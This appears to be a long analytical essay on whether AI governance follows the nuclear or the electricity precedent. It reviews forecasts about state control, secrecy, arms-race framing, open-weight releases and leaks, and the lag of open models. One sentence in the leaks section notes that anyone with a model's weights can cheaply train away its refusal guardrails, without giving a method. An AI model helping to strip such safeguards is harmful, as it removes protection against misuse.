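| 5 | Become a major customer of national champions | Chinese governments' purchases from the firm SenseTime |
| 6 | Block foreign takeovers of AI companies | France's approval rule of January 2018 |
| 7 | Block foreign investment in them | Closer American screening of Chinese investors |
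| 8 | Block partnerships with foreign companies | An American proposal, under discussion in April 2018 |
| 9 | Nationalise key companies | None |

Hogarth expected governments to be much busier "at the bottom of the list" within a few years. Above all, he thought politicians would start asking whether to block or even undo takeovers of important AI start-ups. He was concerned with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, and wondered whether Britain should buy it back.

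How bold Hogarth's forecast was depends on how many steps count as the bottom of the list. The last four include three kinds of blocking, all of which governments were already doing or discussing when he wrote. That March, for example, President Trump had stopped a $117 billion bid for the American chip company Qualcomm. Predicting more blocking was therefore reasonable but not very bold. Predicting nationalisation, the only step that reproduces the state monopoly of 1946, would have been bold. Hogarth did not say it would happen, so his forecast could come true without any government taking over an AI company.

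Commercial motives can explain even the blocking, without the nuclear analogy. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains the same behaviour with strategic-trade theory, which holds that a government can gain by backing its own firms in an industry that a few large companies dominate. AI seemed likely to become such an industry, because more users bring more data, more data improves the product, and a better product attracts more users. A country might then protect its national champions for the same commercial reasons that countries protect aircraft makers. Hogarth's own comparison with oil also supports a commercial explanation.

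Hogarth's parallel with the Manhattan Project was about money. By his figures, the project had no employees in 1941, and within three years it had more than 100,000 and had spent $25 billion in 2016 prices. The US government had at first ignored Szilard, then built an industry as large as American car-making. Hogarth thought governments might similarly come to see AI as important, and that total investment could then rise to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level. His forecast was conditional on that change, and it is hard to score as an unconditional prediction.

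The same essay also contains evidence for the opposite view. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the largest technology companies had spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, and Hogarth put the US government's unclassified spending on AI research at $1.2 billion. Classified spending would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. Companies were therefore already spending about as much on AI in a single year as the whole Manhattan Project had cost, whereas no company in 1941 was doing anything comparable with uranium. A government that wanted to dominate AI would have to overtake an existing industry, so Allen and Chan's forecast of private leadership has stronger support than the nuclear precedent provides for a forecast of government leadership.

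Hogarth also put the computing costs of the leading companies in the hundreds of millions. Allen and Chan's figure of under $1 million was for a capable system, not a company's whole programme, so the two estimates are compatible. Together they suggest that competing with the leaders already cost much more than taking part. Hogarth was still hopeful for countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore, because hundreds of millions is small beside a government's budget.

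Skilled researchers were another possible bottleneck. Hogarth guessed that about 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and compared them with the small group of physicists who could design a bomb in 1940. If such people remain scarce, a small country with some of them could matter a great deal. He also allowed that AI might need only large numbers of competent engineers, in which case the United States and China would have the advantage.

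He made two further predictions that are easier to check. He thought the most likely outcome was that laboratories would stop publishing some key research to keep it from malicious users. He had some evidence for this, since OpenAI had just said in its charter that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. This would resemble Szilard's voluntary campaign and would not require anything like the restricted data law of 1946. He also predicted that the United States would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because Washington would want strong companies to compete with China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had made the same argument for his own company in notes he prepared for a Senate hearing.

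Hogarth used nuclear history as a contrast when he discussed terrorists and rogue states. He quoted the cybersecurity writer Allan Friedman on Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges. Friedman thought building it might have taken the cyber equivalent of the Manhattan Project, but that using it was like dropping the bomb on Hiroshima along with leaflets explaining how to make another without a reactor. Allen and Chan made the same point about leaked copies, and it is a fairly serious problem for anyone who expects AI to remain with a few large states.

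He did not want the nationalism he predicted. He hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good, and suggested that DeepMind and OpenAI lead something like the Baruch Plan. This is a proposal rather than a forecast, so it gets no verdict. But the Baruch Plan is a strange model, because it failed within a year even with the backing of a government that had atomic bombs.

### Dafoe's precedents

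Dafoe, a political scientist, was more cautious than either Hogarth or Allen and Chan. He thought states might try to control AI research, close it to outsiders and treat it as a matter of national security. He left it to later researchers to work out how likely this was and under what conditions it might happen. In 2018 basic AI research was mostly open, and the work companies kept secret usually applied known methods. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as important to military or economic power.

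He also expected security concerns to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations once AI gave a strategic military benefit. This suggests a way to reconcile the two analogies. AI might look like electricity while its value is mainly commercial, and start to look more like nuclear technology when generals conclude that it could decide a war. The idea is reasonable, but a defender of either analogy could use it to explain any result unless somebody specifies beforehand what counts as a strategic military benefit.

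Dafoe drew partly on the history of how governments come to act, and wondered what the AI equivalent might be of a "Sputnik moment", which alarms the public, or of the letter from Einstein and Szilard, which was meant to alarm a president. American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very significant. Within months the government had reorganised its technology policy anyway and was setting up ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. If AI policy works like this, its timing will depend on public shocks as well as on what officials know, so forecasters who follow only the technology will misjudge it.

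Dafoe listed the nuclear arms race among his precedents, along with patent races, industrialisation, electrification and computerisation, and asked how each fails as an analogy. He used the nuclear comparison most directly to describe scale, reporting that AI experts saw about a 10% chance within a decade, and 25% within two, of AI that could change wealth or power at least as much as the nuclear revolution did. Those figures come from a survey about when machines would outperform humans at every task, which is a far more demanding condition. Dafoe also warned that nobody knew whether these experts were good at forecasting.

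By 2019, people in American defence circles commonly ranked AI with fire, electricity and nuclear weapons. That comparison implied no particular policy, and most of what officials said in these years was not much more specific.

### What officials said

On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Fortune (2017) noted that he then called a monopoly "strongly undesirable". He promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it shared its nuclear technologies. Some outlets, however, took his first remark as a plan for Russian domination.

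Putin's promise to share AI know-how as Russia shares its nuclear technology is the clearest nuclear comparison among the official remarks of the period, and it is an odd one. Russia sells power reactors and fuel to other countries, but as a party to the NPT it has promised not to give them weapons. Taken literally, Putin was offering civilian AI and said nothing about military AI, which is roughly the bargain the NPT made. The promise applies only if Russia leads in AI, and his forecast that the leader will rule the world gives no date and doesn't define leadership.

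American defence officials used the bomb as an example of a military lead. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, promoted the Third Offset Strategy, which sought the next advantage in AI and autonomous systems. The United States had offset the Soviet Union's larger armies with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with precision weapons and stealth aircraft in the 1970s and 1980s. This version of nuclear history focuses on getting ahead and leaves out secrecy laws, inspectors and treaties. It also implies that a lead in AI will not last, since the Soviet Union built its own bombs and others later built precision weapons.

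The formal strategies that followed were about investment. HDIAC's *The Future of Destruction*, from a Defense Department information centre, reports that the National Security Strategy of December 2017 acknowledged AI's risks and committed to funding research. A month later, the National Defense Strategy listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that would allow the United States to win future wars. Neither commitment resembles the 1946 Act. They fit the electricity comparison at least as well as the nuclear one, because governments also invest in technologies they don't intend to own.

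In 2018 the British Ministry of Defence rated sixteen forces that would affect future security. It ranked AI first for impact, second for uncertainty, and second for how widely the experts disagreed. These ratings gave the ministry good reason to prepare for several futures, and less reason to bet on one that resembled 1946.

Progress in Washington was slow by the standard of the 1940s. *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), a strategy paper from the Atlantic Council think tank, called American efforts sporadic and uncoordinated. In the foreword, Ash Carter, Work's superior as defence secretary, complained that a coherent strategy had yet to appear. The government had issued an executive order in February 2019 and a Pentagon strategy the next day, and a Senate bill would provide $2.2 billion over five years. That is $440 million a year, or about 5% of Hogarth's figure for the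 Manhattan Project's annual spending. Hogarth could answer that Washington also ignored Szilard at first, and that his own claim was about how fast governments move once they start.

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Work as his deputy. Matheny, who had asked for the Belfer study, was another member. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners found no existing comparison satisfactory. They wrote that the race for AI was unlike the race to the moon and that even electricity was not a good match, but they still quoted Thomas Edison on electricity because they liked his description of its possibilities.

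Their advice was similarly mixed. They wanted the government to double its non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, an effort on roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project, but they left the technology in private hands. They declined to support a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that anyone could verify Russian or Chinese compliance. They were firmer on nuclear weapons, recommending that the United States declare that only humans may order their use and press Russia and China to do the same.

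Schmidt developed the comparison with nuclear technology later that year in a book with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They argued that nuclear technology has civilian and military uses and can destroy on a vast scale, but doesn't spread easily because it needs complicated infrastructure. Railways also have both kinds of use and spread easily, but they are not very destructive. Schmidt and his coauthors thought AI was different because it could have both kinds of use, spread easily and destroy on a vast scale. Allen and Chan had said much the same to the intelligence agencies four years earlier.

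## 2018 to 2020: the competing forecast that AI would spread like electricity

Schmidt and his coauthors listed easy spread as one of several worrying properties of AI. Other writers thought it was the most important one, and that it made nuclear weapons the wrong comparison. Michael Horowitz, who had worked with Allen on the CNAS report, made the most careful case for this view. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, called AI an enabler, more like the combustion engine or electricity than a missile, submarine or tank.

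His argument starts from the fact that image-recognition software can tag holiday photographs, identify products in a shop or sort drone footage, which the Pentagon was trying to do in Project Maven. Nuclear technology also had civilian and military uses, but a country with a power reactor still had to make bomb material, and inspectors could look for that step. A country with good commercial image recognition has much less work to do before it can use the technology militarily, so inspectors have less to look for.

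Commercial incentives also favor the spread of AI. Companies in most industries had reasons to buy or build it, and a company that sees a foreign rival profit from a new technique will try to copy it, whereas nobody copied the atomic bomb for profit. AI researchers published much of their work, and in 2015 Google released its AI software TensorFlow to the public. A government would therefore struggle to keep AI secret or to own all of it.

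### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz based his forecasts on his earlier "adoption capacity" theory. According to this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on what it costs and on how much an armed force has to change to use it.

The cost of adopting a technology depends partly on the price of each unit, which is why only rich countries can afford large aircraft carriers. It also depends on whether the technology has commercial uses, because companies will spread anything that makes money. Railways let armies move much faster, but merchants wanted them as well and built them around the world, so no country could keep an advantage in them for long. Stealth aircraft are expensive, complicated and purely military, and other countries have found them very hard to copy.

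The need for organisational change explains why a country can invent something and still fall behind its rivals in using it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy this approach and failed, even though it was widely known by then.

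This theory fits nuclear weapons as well as it fits railways. A bomb is expensive and has no commercial use, so one would expect it to spread slowly, and Horowitz cites Soviet spying as an example of how countries copy such a technology. The theory therefore doesn't imply in advance that AI will spread like electricity rather than like the bomb. The answer depends on questions about cost, commercial use and organisation, not all of which Horowitz could answer for AI in 2018.

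### Two scenarios

Horowitz therefore described two possible futures. In the commercial one, armed forces would mostly adapt AI that companies had developed for other customers. New techniques would spread quickly, so the first country to have them would benefit only briefly. He thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least follow quickly. The competition would look more like the rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century, when at least five countries had a chance of leading, than the race to the moon, which two governments ran. Since everyone's systems would be about equally good, armed forces would compete on numbers and tactics. Germany, for example, defeated France in 1940 with tanks, radios and aircraft that its opponents also had.

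In the other future, the most important military systems have no civilian equivalent. Software that directs a whole battle at machine speed might be one such system, since few companies need anything similar. Even image recognition might need special protection against hacking and deception. Rivals would then have to steal the technology or make the breakthroughs themselves, and the United States, China and Russia would gain a large lead over other countries. Horowitz called such technology "excludable".

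Expensive computing could have the same effect on commercial AI. If only the richest companies and countries can afford to train the best systems, everyone else has to get them through trade, agreements or theft. Horowitz noted that a finished system needs far less computing power to run than to train. A poor country could therefore run a system it could not afford to train, if someone sold it, published it or let it leak.

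These scenarios cover almost every possible outcome, so events can hardly prove both wrong. But events can disprove the links within each scenario. The link between commercial origin and fast spread is the most vulnerable, because AI could turn out to be both commercial and extremely expensive. Horowitz briefly considered this combination and thought commercial technology would still spread relatively fast, even if advanced uses needed a lot of hardware and expertise.

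Several parts of his argument can be checked:

- **Which countries have companies near the front.** Horowitz wrote only that firms in the four countries "could" get there, so their absence would not strictly refute him. But if none of the four had a company close behind the leaders after eight years, he would have been wrong about how broad the competition would be.
- **How long a lead lasts.** The commercial scenario requires others to match a leading system soon after it appears.
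- **Where armed forces get their AI.** They could adapt commercial products or depend on systems built only for them.
- **Whether one country can win outright.** Horowitz thought it unlikely that anyone would get so far ahead in human-level AI that others could not catch up. Bostrom had taken the opposite possibility very seriously.

Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, which he expected to matter most to armed forces over the next two decades. Respondents to the surveys he cited gave even odds that an AI would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. It is still fair to test his forecast against the general-purpose chatbots of the 2020s, though they arguably fall outside it, because companies developed them for commercial customers and he thought commercial development would make AI spread.

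The history of general-purpose technologies is also less reassuring than the electricity comparison suggests. CNAS pointed out that microelectronics, a highly general-purpose technology, gave the United States a lead in stealth and precision weapons that others took decades to match. AI might favour the leaders for commercial reasons too. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in a 2018 book that AI tends towards monopoly because, as Dafoe also argued, popular products gather the data they need to improve. Lee expected this to concentrate wealth in the United States and China. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that those two countries would receive 70% of nearly $16 trillion in economic gains from AI by 2030, leaving 30% for all other countries, including Brazil and Singapore.

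### The dispute over the phrase "arms race"

Lee's book was also part of an argument about whether the United States and China were in an arms race. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018. Many who preferred to compare AI with electricity wanted people to stop using the phrase, which suggests the Cold War.

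They gave two reasons, that the phrase was dangerous and that it was misleading. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, thought that either a real race or mere talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. The researcher Heather Roff, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, worried that describing a broad technological competition in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that escalate it. In the same issue the magazine's editor, Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, called the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading, partly because AI is many technologies and most of its uses are probably not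 military.

Others thought the phrase was inaccurate. Zwetsloot and his coauthors objected to exaggerated accounts of Chinese strength. Analysts had cited China's $150 billion fund for computer chips as evidence of its edge, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Zwetsloot and his coauthors also quoted Schmidt's 2017 prediction that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. This prediction was bolder than most forecasts of the period because it gave dates, and China had not taken the lead by 2025.

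Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher, tested the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast because of each other. By this standard, growth of 4% to 5% a year is normal and growth above 10% suggests a race. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of over $700 billion. To increase that budget by 10% through AI alone, it would have had to spend about $75 billion on AI the next year. By contrast, the Brookings project estimated that nuclear weapons took 29% of American military spending between 1940 and 1996.

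Scharre's test works better for battleships than for software. Two countries could compete frantically over cheap autonomous weapons without much effect on either budget, and the Future of Life Institute had compared such weapons to Kalashnikovs because they would be cheap. Scharre partly conceded this. He thought armed forces might enter an "arms race in speed", in which each hands more decisions to machines because the other has done so, until people can no longer control the fighting. He also feared that they would skimp on testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 servicemembers.

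Officials kept using the language of a race. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the AI Race". According to Lawfare, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using AI that did not quite do what people intended. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about this attitude eight years earlier. Their warning looks right so far, although an official's willingness to take a risk doesn't show that an accident or a war will follow.

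Some people who rejected the nuclear comparison still used the phrase "arms race". In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Horowitz predicted many AI arms races among many countries, which would differ from earlier races over nuclear weapons and battleships because AI is software, not hardware. Two months before, a CNAS report he had worked on called it "far too simple" to treat AI as merely software, because training the best systems took so much specialised hardware. The report was closer to the truth, and the difference matters a great deal for whether governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it needs.

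### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, one of the critics of the race narrative, later developed a theory of why the spread of a technology matters more than its invention, published in full in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a general-purpose technology has large economic effects only after many industries have learned to use it, which takes a long time, and that the countries that manage this best gain the most. They need education systems and technical associations that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, because a few brilliant inventors are not enough. Most other accounts of how technology changes the balance of power concentrate on who made the breakthrough and who dominated the new industries.

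Ding tested this against three cases: Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. He found that wide adoption explained the outcomes better than dominance of new industries did. A separate 2023 paper contrasted the United States during the second industrial revolution with the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and concluded that people who judge China by its inventions overrate it. Ding expected the United States to be better at spreading AI skills through its economy.

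Ding applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), written with Allan Dafoe, whose research agenda had listed electrification among its precedents. They thought theories of military innovation focused too much on narrow technologies such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. Electricity changed war broadly and after a delay, partly by making whole economies more productive, and it gave the most help to armed forces that could draw on a strong electrical industry. They expected AI to do the same.

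Horowitz mostly uses "diffusion" to mean spread from one country to another, while Ding mostly uses it to mean spread through a country's economy. AI could easily spread quickly between countries but slowly within them, with dozens of countries able to download a system that few of their companies know how to use. If Ding is right, keeping an invention secret also matters less than the nuclear record suggests, because a rival that steals it still has to train its engineers. The Soviet spies at Los Alamos mattered because a country needs only a few successful bomb factories, whereas thousands of its companies have to learn to use electricity well.

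Ding's theory is hard to test by 2026 because he expects the effects to take a long time. His book also came out too late to count as a prediction of anything governments did before 2024.

### Where the comparisons disagree

The forecasts about spread, ownership and control from 2018 to 2020 are much easier to test. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, stated the disagreement most directly: "AI is not like nuclear technology". He thought it was more like computers, which companies develop and many people have. Because anyone could read the research and often download trained models for free, he doubted that governments could prevent access, at least while AI kept its existing form. He compared arms control over AI as a whole to arms control over industrialisation, but thought states might agree to limit particular military uses, as they had with land mines,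 if they could find a way to check software that inspectors cannot see.

Others extended the argument to exports. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) reported that R. David Edelman of MIT thought separating military from civilian AI in export rules "may be impossible". This applies more clearly to algorithms than to chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Horowitz's scenario of expensive computing is compatible with effective controls, so successful chip controls would count against the simple electricity comparison but much less against him.

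Some of the four disagreements are better tests than others. The United States took ownership of its nuclear industry and passed its secrecy law within about a year of Hiroshima, so the nuclear comparison implies that governments should have acted on ownership and secrecy fairly soon after recognising AI's importance. Arms control took decades, so both sides would expect no general AI treaty by 2026, and the lack of one is little evidence for either. An early treaty with inspections would have been strong evidence against the electricity comparison.

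| Issue | If AI follows nuclear weapons | If AI follows electricity | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Governments classify the key research, and rivals need spies or years of work to catch up | Companies and researchers release enough for others to follow quickly | Whether the law keeps leading research secret, and how soon others match the best systems |
| Ownership | Governments own the most capable systems and forbid private ownership | Companies own them, and governments buy, fund and regulate | Who owns the best systems |
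| Materials | Governments ration a scarce input and hold back the countries they deny | Controls leak or fail, because ordinary businesses need the same goods | Whether the denied countries fall well behind |
| Treaties | Rival powers eventually accept limits on AI itself, with inspections | Rival powers limit particular uses at most | Whether any agreement covers AI as a whole and lets outsiders check |

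## Secrecy and the spread of models, 2019 to 2026

The record on secrecy only partly fits the nuclear and electric patterns. The leading American companies became secretive, though no secrecy law required it, and competitors, most of them Chinese, kept matching them within months.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training data and the training code. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing.

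OpenAI called this an experiment and quoted the sentence in its charter about publishing less, which Hogarth had noticed the year before. It did not expect to keep the capability to itself, since some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first, while the field discussed what to publish.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this gave it time to study each version before publishing the next. Several other groups replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part that year, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later changed his mind. Two students at Brown University did publish a copy in August, after using about $50,000 worth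 of computing. When OpenAI had released the second-smallest version in May, one reason it gave was that many groups could by then train something similar.

When OpenAI (2019) released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), so withholding it longer would have achieved little. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made withholding the model pointless, while others credited OpenAI with starting a useful discussion.

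OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for as long as it chose, unlike Szilard, whose 1939 campaign for secrecy ended sooner than he wanted. But this delayed only people who could not train a similar model themselves. GPT-2 also turned out not to be very dangerous, so the episode is a weak test of whether withholding a model prevents harm.

### Trade secrets

OpenAI had at least described GPT-2 in some detail, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", though it had not given competition as a reason in 2019. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. In 2016, Bostrom had allowed for such a reversal.

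Other companies also disclosed less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The research group Epoch AI tries to estimate how much computing went into each important model. The table accompanying *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Emberson and Edwards, 2026) has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it marks the figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

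Hogarth predicted in 2018 that laboratories would stop publishing some key research to keep it from malicious users. They did stop, but commercial rivalry was at least as important a reason, so the forecast was partly right. OpenAI's charter was also right, but the company deserves little credit for predicting its own behaviour. Neither forecast is evidence for the nuclear analogy in particular, since firms in most industries keep valuable methods secret, as the makers of electrical equipment did.

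State secrecy would have been much better evidence. Armed forces and intelligence agencies classify their own work on AI, as they do most of their work. But no known law makes a company's discovery about AI secret from the moment it is made, as the 1946 Act did for atomic data. The closest thing to a threat was reported by the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear age and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is only his account of a private meeting, and no such policy followed.

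Washington moved slightly the other way in the summer of 2026, when it debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). (Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open software.)

Governments have instead begun to require companies to protect their own secrets. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights against theft. A company that follows these rules can still publish everything it knows, which nobody could do with restricted nuclear data.

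### Leaks and free releases

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked in a similar way the year before, 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered it as a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI had meant to publish those weights eventually, so it lost only some time for safety work. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared privately.

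Once a model's weights leak, nobody can take them back. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone with the weights can remove these guardrails easily and cheaply with a little more training. Meta soon stopped trying to control who got its models and released the next version, Llama 2, for most commercial uses in July 2023.

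The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed that a company behind the leaders could publish a model close to the best. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, along with its weights and a paper on the method. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, 130 days earlier, but had not published the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. A week after R1 came out, the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

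The reaction was probably excessive, because R1 affected investors more than customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one did economically valuable work with R1. They think the open-weight models of mid-2026 are different, and that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

The companies that publish their models' weights have changed over time. Meta offered its main model of April 2026, Muse Spark, only as a service, while OpenAI had published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and sells access to others. Amazon released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Companies also keep parts of their open releases secret. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included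 a full account of its training data, so users can run and modify these models but cannot rebuild them.

### How far behind the open models are

The spread of models is usually measured as a lag, the number of days since a closed model first scored as well as the current best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. A single figure therefore depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

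Averages over several months are steadier. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many tests, and the average gap rose from three months to four between its measurements of October 2025 and May 2026. Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task (in skilled human time) a model can complete half the time. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did, and the length that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

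5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

In Mozilla's figures, open models are also improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends held, the open models would catch up in less than a year. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on its index had widened slightly, and such short trends are a poor basis for extrapolation.

The lag is longer on some skills than on others. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, tested hacking and related abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute did too, and Semafor reported its findings in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The lag is also about twice as long on tests with private questions as on those with public ones, according to *How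 far behind are open models*, which uses 17 tests. A likely reason is that some developers train towards the public tests, deliberately or not.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Emberson and Edwards, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| British institute, reported by Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
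| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The second country to build an atomic bomb did so four years after the first, and the fifth did so nineteen years after the first. The longest AI lag in the table is ten months. These figures are not quite comparable, since a country either has a bomb or does not, while the AI figures measure how far a follower trails a leader that keeps improving. Still, Horowitz's commercial scenario required others to match a leading system soon after it appeared, and this part of his forecast proved correct.

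### Companies, countries, costs and users

Horowitz was less successful in predicting which countries would follow. His examples of countries whose companies might lead or follow quickly were Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore, but by December 2026 none of them had a company close to the leaders in general-purpose models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at or near the top in October 2026, and the companies just behind were American or Chinese. Outside the United States and China, the strongest developers were in France and Canada, which were not among his examples.

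Germany has had partial success. Stable Diffusion grew out of research at a Munich university, and some of its creators later founded Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes some of the best image generators. But Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope in language models, stopped competing to build large general ones in 2024. Singapore's publicly funded language model project chose Alibaba's Qwen as a base in 2025, so Singapore is adapting a model built elsewhere, much as Horowitz expected poorer countries to do. Horowitz worded his prediction cautiously enough that it still holds, but the broad competition he pictured has not happened so far.

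Klyman and Piliero describe AI development as spread over "tens of firms and countries". That is right for AI in general, and they cite a count for 2023 of 51 notable models from companies and two from governments. At the frontier it is wrong, partly because, as they also say, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The concentration looks a little like the early Cold War, though no government planned it. (Restrictions on chips are a different matter.)

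Allen and Chan's claim that capable systems might cost under $1 million was badly wrong for the best ones. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. DeepSeek reported a much lower figure for V3, the model on which it built R1. Its final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. Even without staff, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips, that is more than five times Allen and Chan's figure.

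Followers do pay much less than leaders. By the estimates in Emberson and Edwards, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later, with about a eleventh of the computing:

(6.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 11.

The ratio is rough because the GPT-5 figure is speculative. The comparison with GPT-4 is a little firmer. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, used about a fifth as much computing as GPT-4 and scored 146 to its 126.

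The second half of the claim, that a leaked copy would cost almost nothing, is borne out. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk. Running the full model well takes a server that costs a few hundred thousand dollars, but anyone can rent one by the hour. Allen and Chan did not foresee that most copies would be released freely rather than leaked. Small groups can now obtain systems that worry governments, with hacking skills some six months behind the best, because large companies trained them at great expense and gave them away. Overall, the cost claim is partly borne out.

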